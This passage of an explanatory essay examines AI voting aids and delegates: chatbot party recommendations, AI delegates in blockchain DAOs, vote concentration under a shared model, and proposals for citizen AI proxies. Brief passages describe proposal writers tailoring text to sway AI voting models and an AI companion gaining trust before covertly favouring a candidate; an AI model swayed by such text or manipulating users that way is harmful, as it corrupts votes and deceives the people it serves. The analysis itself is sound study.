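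A newer Danish test found a different pattern. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that researchers tested several leading models in February and March 2026, including models behind ChatGPT and Gemini. When the models answered policy questions themselves, their answers placed them at the centre or left of centre. The researchers also asked chatbots to recommend parties to invented voters built from real candidates' answers. The chatbots recommended the Red–Green Alliance on the left, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some models never put the Conservatives, the Liberal party Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first.

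The models' own positions therefore don't predict their advice very well. Shifting their advice to the right would not fix recommendations that name both a left-wing and a right-wing party too often, or help the Dutch centre parties. The Danish researchers gave the models no background material, so a chatbot that looked up the parties' programmes might have done better. Candidates' answers may also be more consistent than ordinary voters' answers, which would make the invented voters easier to match than real ones.

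Websites built specifically for voting advice can also be unreliable. Before the Dutch municipal elections of March 2026, local media reported that AI voting aids were recommending parties that didn't exist or weren't standing. In *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie)* (Bikker and Heerma, 2026), a set of parliamentary questions and answers, the interior minister says such systems remain unreliable even with very strict instructions. One of the sites, keus.nl, ran on Claude. Its creator took it offline, and *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker (ChristenUnie) over het bericht dat AI-gegenereerde stemhulpen kiezers misleiden* (Ministerie van BZK, 2026) reports that a notice on the site described it as an interesting experiment with too many flaws.

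The minister also said that no Dutch body had the power to act against an unreliable AI voting aid. The data protection authority wants AI systems that give voting advice to meet the EU's rules for "high-risk" systems. Those rules would cover accuracy and consistency, but the EU has postponed them until at least December 2027. For now, the authority wants companies to stop their chatbots from giving any voting advice, but it found that their existing measures to prevent it often failed.

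Voters may have little time to notice mistakes. The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) notes that many people use voting aids only days before an election. A more limited chatbot might serve them better. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien describe one such chatbot, Wahl.Chat, built for Germany's 2025 election. It bases its answers on party manifestos and tells the user when a party hasn't addressed a question. Voters can check its answers against the manifestos, though it may still summarise them badly.

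### Would Hall's remedies work?

Hall's main advice to anyone building an AI voting system is to write a detailed rubric, a list of criteria for judging proposals, that focuses on what a proposal would require rather than how its author presents it. For the Microsoft proposal, the rubric might cover what the company would have to publish, what it already publishes, and whether the extra information would help shareholders. Hall's ISS system gives this idea some support, since its detailed instructions made it harder to sway. But the model still has to read the proposal to apply the rubric, and misleading text could affect that step too. A rubric also can't remove the need for judgement, as ISS's growing number of case-by-case guidelines shows.

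Publishing the rubric would let outsiders check the votes against it. *Pilot Service*, an experimental website that recommends votes on shareholder proposals, discloses its standard instructions and the version of the model it uses. But proposal writers could use the same information to tailor their text to the model. A fund could publish its principles before the voting season and release the exact instructions afterwards, which would allow checks while making the system somewhat harder to target.

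Hall also wants AI companies to warn users when small changes in wording alter a recommendation. This is probably his most practical suggestion, because software could put each proposal to the delegate several times in different words and send the vote to a person whenever the answers differed. If this happened for 5% of votes, the 2,500 hours that JPMorgan might need to review every vote would fall to 125. But the check would miss a delegate that gives the same wrong answer every time, such as a chatbot that recommends GroenLinks-PvdA to every moderately left-wing voter.

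Hall also suggests letting users choose among ideologically diverse models. This would reduce the benefit of tailoring a proposal to any one model, and it would help users whose views are far from the usual defaults. But most people would probably keep whichever model came with their phone or their fund, and different models can make similar errors. Users would also need to know how the models differ. Few investors could guess that Gemini recommends split votes much more often than Perplexity, and they couldn't learn this from a label such as "conservative" or "progressive".

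Hall recommends treating AI as one adviser among several, and says he won't let his own delegate vote unsupervised again anytime soon. This is sensible for an important vote, as long as the advisers don't all rely on the same information. An investor who consults both the proxy adviser ISS and a chatbot may think she has two opinions when the chatbot has largely repeated ISS's. She could ask the chatbot for its recommendation before ISS publishes its own, or tell it to leave out proxy advisers' views, and then compare its reasons with ISS's. She is unlikely to do this for minor votes, so the quality of those votes will depend mostly on how well someone tested the delegate beforehand.

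## AI delegates in blockchain organisations and the concentration of votes

Hall kept the final vote for himself, but in some blockchain organisations AI delegates already cast the votes. For a few months in 2025, one group of these delegates controlled the votes attached to tokens worth about $3.5 million.

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a body whose members use blockchain tokens to vote on its rules and funds. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers maintain together, so no single company controls it. Each token usually counts as one vote, so members can get more votes by buying more tokens, as investors can with shares.

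### How a DAO votes

Arbitrum, a network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, takes about five weeks to decide on a proposal if all goes smoothly, according to Dune's *Arbitrum DAO the Evolution of Decentralized Governance*. Members discuss the proposal on a forum for at least a week and then take a non-binding poll. If the poll favours the proposal, delegates cast binding votes on the blockchain.

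Following proposals is a lot of work, and most members have too few tokens to affect the result. Beccuti and Schneider (2026), in *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance*, point out that even people who care about the outcome then have little reason to vote or to study the proposals. Event Horizon, which builds AI delegates for DAOs, counted more than 3,000 voters in Arbitrum's DAO in early 2025. Only about 280 of them voted with at least 1,000 of Arbitrum's ARB tokens, together worth about $500 at the time.

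Many DAOs therefore let members delegate their votes to other people. On the Cardano blockchain, holders can pass their votes to "delegated representatives". The NEAR blockchain has a similar system called House of Stake, in which holders lock up tokens in return for votes. According to House of Stake, 425 addresses had locked tokens by March 2026, but only 139 had delegated to another address. Most of those who delegated chose someone they already knew or trusted. Some delegates had gathered a lot of voting power but hardly voted.

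Evidence from NEAR complicates attempts to improve delegates by paying them. Beccuti and Schneider, of the Cardano Foundation, assume in their model that delegates who study proposals harder attract more delegated votes, but this often didn't happen at NEAR. They propose paying only the delegates who vote with a sufficiently large winning majority. In their model, this can give delegates a reason to vote for what they think is right, but it may also leave room for them to vote insincerely.

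Payment rules designed for people may work badly for AI delegates. ENS, which runs a naming system for blockchain addresses, designed a pilot programme that rewards delegates who voted on at least seven of the last ten proposals. An AI delegate can qualify by voting on everything, however badly. Delegates running on the same model would also tend to vote together, so a rule that rewards agreement could pay several delegates for duplicating one model's judgement.

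### NEAR's planned delegate

NEAR Foundation's *AI Governance Product Roadmap* set out three products. By the end of 2025, a dashboard would help people assess proposals. From early 2026, a "Delegate Agent" would vote on their behalf, and a "Manager Agent" would then add and remove committee members. The roadmap describes the Manager Agent as deciding who makes decisions rather than making them, but choosing a committee's members could easily matter more than casting one vote.

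Only the dashboard seems to have appeared. NEAR's *AI Governance Dashboard (Alpha)* announced a test version that summarises proposals, screens them against a rubric and answers questions, but has no votes of its own. The team planned to add a preview of the voting agent before the public launch, but then stopped adding features to improve the existing ones. House of Stake's plan for April to December 2026 doesn't mention an AI delegate. The plan and the roadmap came from separate teams, so the foundation may not have abandoned the idea, but neither team has reported any votes by the agent.

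The design still matters because the agent would have voted according to the dashboard's evaluations. These initially covered whether a proposal was clear and complete, and whether it fitted NEAR's mission, values and current strategic priorities. A token holder who disagreed with those priorities would have had a delegate that voted in line with them. Personalised versions came later in the roadmap. One forum member replied that it was too early to give such an agent much voting power and asked for a limit on it.

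Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, has proposed that a model vote according to an individual token holder's preferences. Event Horizon has built agents that work in a similar way.

### Event Horizon's agents

Event Horizon's agents cast votes. In September 2024, Arbitrum's DAO delegated 7 million ARB tokens from its treasury for one year to a pool that Event Horizon ran. Members with few tokens could vote in the pool and so direct a much larger block of votes. Event Horizon (2024) reported about 15 voters per proposal that October, but a critic on the forum recalled that it had predicted more than 2,600.

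Event Horizon concluded that its users wanted a say but didn't want to read forums or attend calls. In early 2025 it gave each user an AI agent. Users set up their agents by answering a few questions, which took less than two minutes. The number of voters rose from about 10 to 150 in two weeks.

This measures something different from the earlier counts, because once a user has created an agent, it votes on every new proposal by default. Someone who tried the service once and never came back would still count as a voter months later. Event Horizon argued that 10,000 agents voting with 90% accuracy would be better than 10 people voting for themselves. That may be true, but its report on the first half of the experiment gives no measurement of the agents' accuracy. Event Horizon also suggested treating continued use as a sign that users were satisfied, but this would count users who had forgotten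 their agents as satisfied.

According to Event Horizon's *Technical specifications*, it copies each proposal to its own voting page and gives every agent the proposal, related discussions, and a record of its user's personality and past requests. Each agent votes for, against or to abstain, and writes down its reasons. Voting in the pool closes 24 hours before the DAO's vote does, and Event Horizon then casts all of the pool's tokens for the winning option.

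This winner-take-all rule lets a small majority decide how the whole pool votes. If 76 agents vote yes and 74 vote no, the pool casts all 7 million ARB for yes. If it divided its tokens in proportion, yes would lead by only about 93,000 ARB. Event Horizon said each of its voters represented about 43,000 ARB, but the losing voters' share counts for the side they opposed.

The rule also made the pool an attractive target. Shortly before the switch to agents, somebody appears to have used several fake accounts to vote, which is known as a Sybil attack. With 15 honest voters, an attacker would need only 16 fake accounts to direct the whole pool. Event Horizon, which also chose the model and signed the votes, responded by tracking internet addresses, reading users' conversations with their agents for suspicious similarities, and reserving the right to freeze groups of agents. It accepted that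 these measures centralised power but thought the trade-off justified because the pool was free to use.

In May 2025 L2BEAT, a delegate that had supported the original experiment, asked the DAO to reconsider the delegation. The pool was by then the 19th largest delegate, almost entirely because of the treasury's tokens. L2BEAT liked the idea of experimenting with agents but said the DAO had never approved it. Members could leave the delegation unchanged, cut it to 100,000 ARB or end it. The forum thread *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* records that the cut won the most votes and that 6.9 million ARB went back to the treasury. The pool seems to have kept voting, since Goverland's *[ARBITRUM] Rewarding Active Delegates (RAD) Program* shows a later Arbitrum proposal on Event Horizon's page.

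### When everyone picks a better judge

Delegation in DAOs usually stops with the first delegate. In liquid democracy, delegates can pass on the votes they receive, so votes can move along a chain and end up with a few people. But votes can become concentrated even when no delegate passes them on.

Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if 1,001 voters are each right 55% of the time and vote independently, their majority is right about 99.9% of the time. Each voter would judge better by copying an AI agent that is right 70% of the time. But if they all delegate to it, the group relies on a single judgement and is right only 70% of the time.

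The damage starts long before everyone delegates:

| Voters who delegate to the agent | How often the group is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% |
| 51 | 98% |
| 101 | 81% |
| 201 | 70% |
| 1,001 | 70% |

When the agent is wrong, the people who still vote for themselves have to outvote its block. With 201 votes delegated, the other 800 voters would have to vote against it by at least 501 to 299. This almost never happens if each of them is right 55% of the time, so the agent controls the result with a fifth of the votes.

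Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2018) proved a general version of this problem in *Liquid Democracy*. They studied rules that tell voters when to delegate on a question with one correct answer, assuming that people delegate only to better-informed people. A rule is "local" if it uses only information about a voter's own contacts and which of them are better judges than she is. For an electorate $E$, the gain from a rule is the change in the probability of a correct result:

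$$\text{gain}(E)=P_{\text{delegation}}(E)-P_{\text{direct}}(E)$$

They asked whether a local rule could meet two conditions:

- Positive gain: there is some fixed amount $\gamma>0$ such that, for every sufficiently large number of voters, at least one electorate of that size gains $\gamma$ or more.
- Do no harm: for any $\varepsilon>0$, however small, no sufficiently large electorate loses more than $\varepsilon$. Any losses must therefore shrink towards zero as electorates grow.

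No local rule meets both. Suppose, for example, that all the voters know the same person, who is right 70% of the time. If each voter is right 45% of the time, a large group voting directly is nearly always wrong, and delegating to that person raises its accuracy to 70%. If each voter is right 55% of the time, delegating lowers the group's accuracy from nearly 100% to 70%. A local rule has to treat both groups the same way, because in each one every voter knows one better judge. It therefore either makes the second group less accurate by having voters delegate or leaves the first nearly always wrong. The full proof also covers rules that are partly random.

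### Does the theorem count against delegation in practice?

The theorem shows that no local rule is safe in every possible network, but delegation may still help in the networks that people actually form if it spreads votes widely enough. For example, suppose the 1,001 voters delegate to 91 agents with 11 votes each, and each agent is independently right 70% of the time. The majority is then right more than 99.99% of the time, slightly better than direct voting.

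*In Defense of Liquid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2023) treats delegation as a random process and finds conditions under which no delegate in a large group is likely to collect too many votes. In one of its models, people who know less are more likely to delegate, but they choose their delegates at random. Delegation then helps because better-informed people are more likely to vote directly, and the delegated votes don't all go to the same person.

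That result is reassuring about delegation among friends and colleagues, but much less so about delegation to AI. People don't choose AI models at random, and a few popular models could easily attract most of the votes. A model can also serve a million people, which no human delegate would have time to do.

People may also delegate too much even when they have a good idea of who knows more. Campbell, Casella and colleagues (2022) ran two experiments on this in *Liquid Democracy. Two Experiments on Delegation in Voting*. In the laboratory, participants knew exactly how reliable their own information and the experts' information were. They still delegated two to three times as often as theory predicted, and their groups did worse than under ordinary majority voting. Letting people abstain also worked better than letting them delegate. In the online experiment, participants judged images without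 knowing anyone's exact accuracy. They overestimated the experts, and delegation again did worse than majority voting.

These experiments used human experts, so they don't show how often people would delegate to AI. People could be more tempted to delegate to an AI agent, since that also saves them the work of finding out who the experts are. Someone who overestimates how well informed an AI system is would probably make the same mistake.

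A stronger argument for delegation in DAOs is that very few members vote. The 99.9% figure assumes that all 1,001 people vote. If only 15 do, as in Event Horizon's early votes, and each is right 55% of the time, the majority is right only 65% of the time, so a single agent that is right 70% of the time would do better. It would take about 30 such voters to outperform the agent. Delegation may therefore improve the group's decisions if agents replace people who would not have voted, but it is more dangerous if they replace active voters.

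These calculations, like the jury theorem, don't apply where DAO members disagree about what the treasury is for. The danger of concentrating votes is then that one delegate's preferences replace everybody else's.

### Many agents, one model

Event Horizon's pool had about 150 agents, each with its own account and one vote. Counted separately, no agent had much power within the pool, but according to the specifications they all "share the same weights", meaning that one language model runs all of them. The agents also share a library of documents and differ only in the information they have about their users.

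Suppose 1,001 such agents vote on questions of fact, and the model misunderstands one proposal in five. On those proposals each agent has only a 30% chance of voting correctly, because most users' notes don't correct the misunderstanding. On the others it has an 80% chance. Each agent is then right 70% of the time overall:

$$0.8\times 0.8+0.2\times 0.3=0.7$$

But the majority is almost always right on the proposals the model usually gets right and almost always wrong on the rest, so it is right only 80% of the time. Adding another hundred thousand agents wouldn't raise that figure. If the 91 delegates in the earlier example all ran on this model, they would lose their advantage over direct voting for the same reason.

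Real agents may share fewer errors than this, especially if their users give them detailed instructions. Event Horizon hasn't published enough data to tell. In one vote listed by Goverland, a website that tracks DAO votes, the pool's votes were 199 for a proposal and 20 against. That majority could have come from a shared model or from users who agreed with each other. Event Horizon could find out by running the same users' instructions through several models and asking some of the users how they would have voted.

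### Caps, expiry dates, disclosure and overrides

The most direct way to deal with concentration is to cap the number of votes that one delegate can hold. Kahng and colleagues showed that a rule with such a cap can meet both of their conditions under some further assumptions. Applying the cap requires knowing where other people's votes have gone, so the rule isn't local. A DAO can apply it more easily than most groups because its delegations are usually public.

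Arbitrum's cut to 100,000 ARB capped the voting power of one delegate, the pool. L2BEAT chose a figure that would keep the pool a meaningful delegate but too small to decide a vote by itself. Event Horizon had suggested instead that the pool abstain whenever a vote was contentious and the pool's tokens were likely to decide it. That would have prevented most of the harm, but the agents would then have voted only when their votes made no difference to the result.

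One operator can get around a cap on each account's votes by running a thousand accounts. The 91 agents in the example each hold only about 1% of the votes, so a 2% cap would never apply, even if they all ran on one model. A cap on the combined votes of all delegates that use the same model would work better, but a DAO can enforce it only if it knows which model each delegate uses.

That is the best reason for requiring delegates to disclose their models. Event Horizon discloses in its specifications that its agents share a model but doesn't name it, so a DAO couldn't tell whether another supplier's agents ran on the same one. Operators could also lie about which model they use. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents and blockchains, describes cryptographic proofs and secure hardware that can verify how software ran. These methods might confirm which model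 produced a vote, but not whether the vote was a good one. The survey also notes that nobody can yet formally verify a large language model against a specification, as one can with a simple rule-based program.

Expiry dates end delegations that people have forgotten. They would have returned some of the votes held by NEAR's inactive delegates. The treasury's delegation to Event Horizon had a one-year limit, which would have forced a review even if L2BEAT had done nothing. However, some holders won't renew, and their votes will then be lost. Arbitrum was already struggling to reach the minimum turnout for valid decisions, and some delegates opposed the cut to Event Horizon's votes partly for that reason. A sensible compromise would give delegations a fairly long term but end them early if the operator replaces the model, since the holder never chose the new one.

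Event Horizon also promised that users could override their agents at any time, and it later added a preview of each agent's vote. Soon after the agents launched, one user wrote on the forum that every attempt to override a vote had failed. Users could choose their own vote only by telling the agent how to vote, so even a manual vote depended on Event Horizon's software. A successful override changed only one vote within the pool, and if most of the other agents disagreed, the pool's tokens still went to the other side.

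The right to override protects a user who pays attention, but it would rarely stop a shared error from deciding the group's vote. When the model in the example misinterprets a proposal, about 700 of the 1,001 agents vote wrongly, and some 200 users would have to override their agents to change the result. On Habermolt, fewer than one user in ten ever revised an opinion. At that rate, about 60 users would override their agents, and probably far fewer on any one proposal.

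A few people assigned to watch for such errors might do better. The group that held the treasury's tokens for Arbitrum could veto the pool's votes, and Event Horizon planned to give it 22 hours after each pool vote to do so. Event Horizon also promised to warn the group about close results and sudden late rises in turnout. Those warnings could catch an attack with fake accounts, but a shared misunderstanding might well produce a large, steady majority and trigger neither warning.

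## Proposals for public votes: one agent per citizen, or advice only

AI delegates would need a stronger justification in public votes than in DAOs. A DAO member who dislikes how the delegates vote can sell her tokens and leave, but a citizen can't leave her country so easily, and its laws bind her whether or not she voted. No country or state appears to let an AI system cast a citizen's vote, so the dispute is about proposals.

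### A delegate that votes on every bill

In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI delegate that would read and vote on every piece of legislation. She sees this as a return to direct democracy, in which citizens decide on laws themselves. In a large society, nobody has time to study every bill personally. If a parliament votes 500 times a year and each bill takes half an hour to understand, a citizen would need 250 hours a year, or more than six working weeks.

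The proposal looks most attractive when compared with what voters have now. Like Hidalgo's digital twins, a delegate would spare a voter from having to accept all of one party's policies. If she disliked how it voted, she could change its instructions the same day instead of waiting for the next election. Her views would also count in every decision, even if her party never won her district. Direct votes alone don't achieve this, because so few people take part. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) reports that only 1,703 of Aarau's 14,310 eligible voters, about 12%, took part in its budget vote.

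Lavi wants the delegate to reflect its owner's political opinions, moral intuitions and views on how to spend public money. The owner would decide how much freedom to give it and could step in on particular matters. Lavi compares this to hiring a lawyer, who pursues the client's goals with knowledge the client lacks. But this would leave a lot for the delegate to decide. For example, economists disagree about the effects of rent caps, so if a tenant told her delegate only that she wanted lower rents, her vote on a cap would depend on which economists' view it used.

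Lavi relies on a constitution to guard against rash majorities, with a separate procedure for changing fundamental rules. She also suggests making the delegates harder to manipulate by controlling their sources of information, which could be a broad mix, a narrow list or each citizen's own selection. A personal selection gives the citizen the most control, but her delegate might then read only sources that agree with her. Lavi does not address model errors and bias, and her whole proposal is conditional on someone solving them. That is a big condition, given how badly simulated voters matched individual ballots from Aarau's real budget vote.

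Even perfectly accurate delegates could pass laws that don't fit together. Suppose a country with a balanced budget votes on three bills, and its citizens fall into three equal groups:

| | Cut taxes | Raise spending | Ban new borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second group | No | Yes | Yes |
| Third group | Yes | Yes | No |
| Result | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Each group has a coherent plan, but the government can't carry out all three laws at once. Members of a parliament can bargain over a package of laws. Lavi's delegates only vote on each bill, so they would need a way to negotiate too.

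Her replies about privacy are less convincing. She argues that armies and banks largely manage to protect their digital systems, that people care less about political anonymity than they used to, and that they may not need it once power is widely shared. But a leaked vote can't be put right the way a bank refunds a stolen payment, because nobody can make an employer forget how an employee voted. And although many people share their politics online, the secret ballot is there to protect those who don't want to. Ballot secrecy is already hard to protect. *The secret ballot has been an article of faith in US elections* (Brumback, 2026) describes a flaw in Georgia's voting equipment that lets someone sort the digital ballot records into the order in which people voted, and so potentially match voters to their ballots. Researchers found the flaw in 2022, and security experts are now more worried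 about it because AI can do the technical work.

Lavi considers power the most serious problem, because a central organisation would have to set up the system and its leaders would then have to give up their power. She answers with a version of Pascal's wager. If nobody develops the model, it will never be used, and if somebody does, there is at least a slight chance that it will be. This argument leaves out the risk that a government might build the system and keep control of it, along with a record of every citizen's political views. If $p$ is the chance that the system works as intended, $G$ the gain, $q$ the chance that somebody captures it and $L$ the loss, the bet is worthwhile only if $pG>qL$. If the gain and loss were of similar size, success would have to be more likely than capture, and Lavi herself calls the chance of success slight.

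### A proxy that asks when it is unsure

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders describe a more gradual route in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from their book *Rewiring Democracy*. They think AI assistants could advise people on donations, candidates and ballot measures, and could help voters deal with hundreds of measures on one ballot. They consider the later steps much more speculative. People might authorise a proxy to vote for them, and ballots could then offer many detailed options instead of a yes or no on fixed wording. Eventually, millions of proxies might debate and vote in one vast legislature.

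Proxies could also represent groups that can't vote, such as children, animals or future generations. But most of them couldn't correct a proxy that got their interests wrong, so whoever wrote its instructions would in effect have an extra say.

For an ordinary voter, the proxy would act alone when her past behaviour made her position clear, and ask her when it didn't. It could also guess her answer to a new question and check with her, so that both would learn how far to trust its guesses. This safeguard is sensible, but showing that a proxy is reliable takes many checks. Even after 20 correct guesses out of 20, its true error rate could be as high as about 14%. The voter should also answer before seeing the guess, because Schneier and Sanders fear that people will start to believe the AI's version of their preferences.

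Their other fears include hacking and proxies that lean towards the views of the company that built them. The most foundational, they say, is that people will forget how to do democracy. Citing Aristotle, they argue that people form their political preferences through education, discussion and debate, so a proxy can't simply discover preferences that are already there. For now, they favour AI that gets people more involved. That is hard to combine with saving people time, because a proxy has to consult its owner often to give her much practice, which leaves her with much of the work.

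### Helping people deliberate

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, reject vote delegation and want AI to help more people deliberate for themselves. Citizens' assemblies cost too much to include many people, but online a model could prompt people to reflect before they post, summarise thousands of contributions and keep the discussion civil, at little extra cost per person. The model would be kept separate from formal decisions. They want AI to make information easier to get without shortening the thinking, because people change their views by working through other people's reasons.

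The benefits they list, such as better knowledge and less hostility between parties, come from studies of participants in organised discussions. Making discussion easier might attract more people, but someone with two jobs may still have no time to take part, whereas Lavi's delegate would at least vote on their behalf.

AI can still influence votes when it only gives advice. Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*, reports that nearly 5% of voters had already used chatbots to decide how to vote before the UK's local elections in May 2026, and one in seven were open to it. She warns that companies could let advertisers or campaigns influence the answers. She also cites a follow-up study by the Dutch data protection authority, done before the March 2026 municipal elections, in which chatbots recommended local parties much less often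 than national ones. Even so, she wants to keep chatbot advice available and reduce its risks.

### A counted vote and an inferred will

AI could also replace the ballot. A model could read what millions of people have written, infer what they want as a group and give the government a decision. Some political theorists welcome AI summaries of public opinion but argue that they should never be binding, because counting votes has advantages over inferring what people want.

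In a vote count, each citizen fills in her own ballot, and each ballot adds one vote. The losing side can watch the counting and ask for a recount, so everybody can see that each person counts equally. When a model summarises a million essays, nobody can check that it gave them equal weight. It may have given one person's essay more weight because it was better written.

It's also doubtful that a group has a single will for the model to find. Suppose nine residents rank three projects. Five rank a tram first, buses second and a cycle path third. The other four rank buses first, the cycle path second and the tram third. If only first choices count, the tram wins by five to four. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice one, buses win by 13 points to 10. Both rules are reasonable, and a town can pick one before the vote so that the losers know how they lost. A model that infers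 the town's will may in effect choose a rule without anyone noticing.

A government that claimed to know exactly what the people wanted could also treat its opponents as opponents of the people. After an election, the winners can claim only that a majority voted for them, so the losers are free to argue that the majority was wrong and try again. People who thought the model was wiser than they were might not even feel qualified to object.

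These theorists also appeal to a right to a human decision, the idea that people are entitled to have a person decide certain matters that affect them. A minister or judge can be questioned about her reasons, blamed for bad ones and removed from office. A language model can produce a plausible reason for almost anything, and may give a different one if asked again.

One objection is that people, including ministers, also invent respectable reasons for decisions they made on other grounds, sometimes without realising it. The reply is that a minister is still responsible for what she did and can suffer for betraying principles that are supposed to matter to her, whereas a model has nothing to lose. This reply is only partly convincing, because a law could hold the officials or companies that run the model responsible. It is also a better argument against letting a model govern than against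 letting it fill in one person's ballot, since ordinary voters don't have to give reasons.

Lavi's proposal avoids some of this criticism because her delegates cast votes that people can count. But each delegate must first infer how its owner would vote. Anyone could confirm that each person had one delegate, but not that the delegates represented their owners equally well. If they represented liberals more accurately than conservatives, as the models in the Brazilian experiment did, citizens would have unequal influence even though each had one vote.

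A summary labelled advisory is still binding in practice if ministers adopt it every time without discussion, much as ISS's recommendations are for a fund that never changes its default votes.

### Agents in democracies under strain

AI agents could worsen several problems that already strain many democracies. Office workers who lose their jobs to agents may turn to leaders who promise drastic change. Agents that post false claims with plausible arguments and sources could drive people out of online debate. The companies that supply agents could become richer and gain more control over what people do online. Leaders who want to weaken courts and the press could use agents to watch their critics.

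AI could also create newer threats. Political advertising rarely changes people's votes, but an AI companion could gain someone's trust over months before it began to favour a candidate. A new owner of the company behind it could also change which candidate it favoured. Agents could attack the digital systems that elections and public services depend on. Replacing government officials with software built to obey could also remove a check on leaders, because an official may refuse an improper order.

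Citizens would have good reason to want their own agents in these conditions. An agent could help someone stick to her long-term goals, or warn her when a website or companion was trying to manipulate her. It could argue her case when a benefits office wrongly stopped her payments, or help thousands of tenants organise against a landlord. But the agent would have to work for her, and one from a large platform company might put the company's interests first.

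Democracies already delegate a great deal to lawyers, parties and public agencies, so it would be odd to rule out AI agents entirely. The case for excluding them is stronger for the vote itself, because people who lose a vote need a simple procedure they can follow and challenge. Agents could still do other work, such as arguing for a tenant, without affecting that procedure.

### If the delegate were always right

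Even if a delegate always cast the vote that its principal would have cast after careful thought, something might still be lost, and better models couldn't fix that loss.

Lavi would probably answer that very little would be lost, because the citizen would have more influence than she has now and could still vote herself whenever she wanted. This seems right if the point of voting is to affect the result, because a delegate's vote counts as much as her own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Rationality of Voting* gives other reasons to vote, including a belief that one has a moral obligation to do so. Whether a delegate could meet that obligation depends on whether it is a duty someone else can carry out for her, like filing taxes, or one she must carry out herself, like jury duty.

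Schneier and Sanders would say that people lose the experience that forms their views. Their point also complicates the question. If a citizen never discusses a bill, the delegate has to predict what she would have thought after a discussion that didn't happen. She might have favoured the bill after talking to a nurse and opposed it after talking to a shopkeeper, so there may be no single considered vote to match.

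Enríquez and colleagues are mainly concerned with what would be lost between citizens. People who deliberate have to justify their views to one another and sometimes come to respect the other side, and accurate predictions can't replace that. Low and colleagues see a "legitimacy gap" in all representation, because someone else decides on people's behalf.

Opponents of binding AI decisions would add that the public couldn't know that the delegates were always right. If a law passed by 51% to 49%, the losers would want proof. The only complete proof would be to ask every citizen to think carefully and then vote, which the delegates were supposed to make unnecessary.

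The last of these answers is the most persuasive because it applies even to citizens who don't want to deliberate. How much the others matter depends on what the delegates replace. Few citizens think about most bills now, so they would lose little deliberation of their own. But elected representatives debate those bills in public and under their own names, and that debate would end if delegates that don't debate replaced them.

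### What the law allows

A citizen can already ask a chatbot how to vote and copy its answer onto her ballot, but letting software submit the ballot would go further. Britain allows voters to appoint a proxy, but the proxy must be a person who is eligible to vote. In the United States, *Choosing Representatives by Proxy Voting*, an essay from around 2015, proposed letting people delegate their votes to someone else or have an unused ballot count for a chosen party. According to the essay, no known American jurisdiction allowed delegated voting, even to a human.

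In *What happens when voters cede their ballots to AI agents?*, the law professor Frazier imagines a state that lets an AI clone fill in a citizen's ballot after studying her tax returns, social media and streaming accounts. Turnout reaches nearly 90%, AI agents cast about a third of the votes, and a losing candidate sues. The state replies that it has the power to decide how elections work, that no federal law bans AI agents, and that proxy voting was fairly common in colonial America. Frazier thinks the candidate should win because the Constitution rules out counting any vote that a human didn't explicitly cast, but he offers little legal argument for this interpretation.

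### What each safeguard protects

The safeguards for AI delegates protect different things, so a system with several of them could still have a serious gap.

| Safeguard | What it mainly protects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation before each vote | The citizen's authority over her vote | Approval without reading |
| Revocation | Her freedom to leave | Harm from earlier votes |
| Record of reasons | Her ability to correct the delegate | Reasons that don't explain the vote |
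| Secrecy of her preferences | Her freedom from pressure | A delegate that misunderstands her |
| Public or plural provision of models | Independence from one supplier | Errors that several models share |
| Independent audit | Accuracy and equal treatment | Changes made after the audit |

Confirmation matters most for the legal question, because the delegate becomes an adviser and the citizen casts the vote herself. At one minute each, confirming 500 votes would take her about eight hours a year. The system would need a rule for when she doesn't respond. If it abstains, busy people lose their votes again, and if it votes anyway, it is still acting as a delegate. As on Habermolt, few people may look closely at what they confirm. A reasonable compromise would require confirmation for major laws and for votes where the delegate was unsure.

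A record of a delegate's reasons can conflict with ballot secrecy. A vote buyer can't normally check how people voted, which makes bribes a poor investment. A delegate's log would give the buyer proof, and an employer could demand to see it. The log might reveal more than a ballot, because it would also show how the voter was likely to vote in future. Revocation can help if it lets the voter change a vote in private before the count. Estonia applies this idea to internet voting by letting people vote again and counting only the last vote.

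The choice of provider affects secrecy too. A public model would free citizens from companies that sell advertising, but a government that ran it might be able to read everyone's political views. Several competing models would let people switch if they lost trust in one. Lavi points out that much of the technology is open source, so citizens might be able to run a delegate without relying on a large company. Running it on their own devices would also make it easier to keep their preferences private, though many people would need help to set it up.

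The voting rule offers less protection here than in Aarau's budget vote, because proportional methods can't help with a single bill that either passes or fails.

An audit could test whether delegates serve everyone equally well. Auditors would ask a random sample of citizens to vote on real bills before seeing their delegates' choices, then compare how often the two votes matched in different groups. With 1,000 people from each of two groups and one vote per person, they could estimate the gap between the groups' match rates to within about four percentage points. They would have to repeat the test whenever a supplier changed its model. To keep the votes secret, the software could compare them on each person's device and report only whether they matched.

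## AI forecasters against the best human forecasters

Unlike an AI delegate's vote, a forecast can be checked against the outcome. In the public contests of 2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters. But those contests mostly use short-term questions with clear answers, and groups often need forecasts on longer-term or less clear-cut questions.

### How an AI forecaster works

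Most AI forecasters run on the same general models as the popular chatbots. Their developers add a "scaffold", a program that takes the model through a long research process. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, describes asking a system from the startup FutureSearch how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. It put the probability at 7%, mainly because several unlikely things would all have to happen, such as vaccines against hundreds of viruses and wide public use of them. A rival system from the startup Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human expert gave 5 to 10%. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three could be wrong for the same reason, and nobody will know until 2040.

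The details differ between systems, but many follow roughly these steps:

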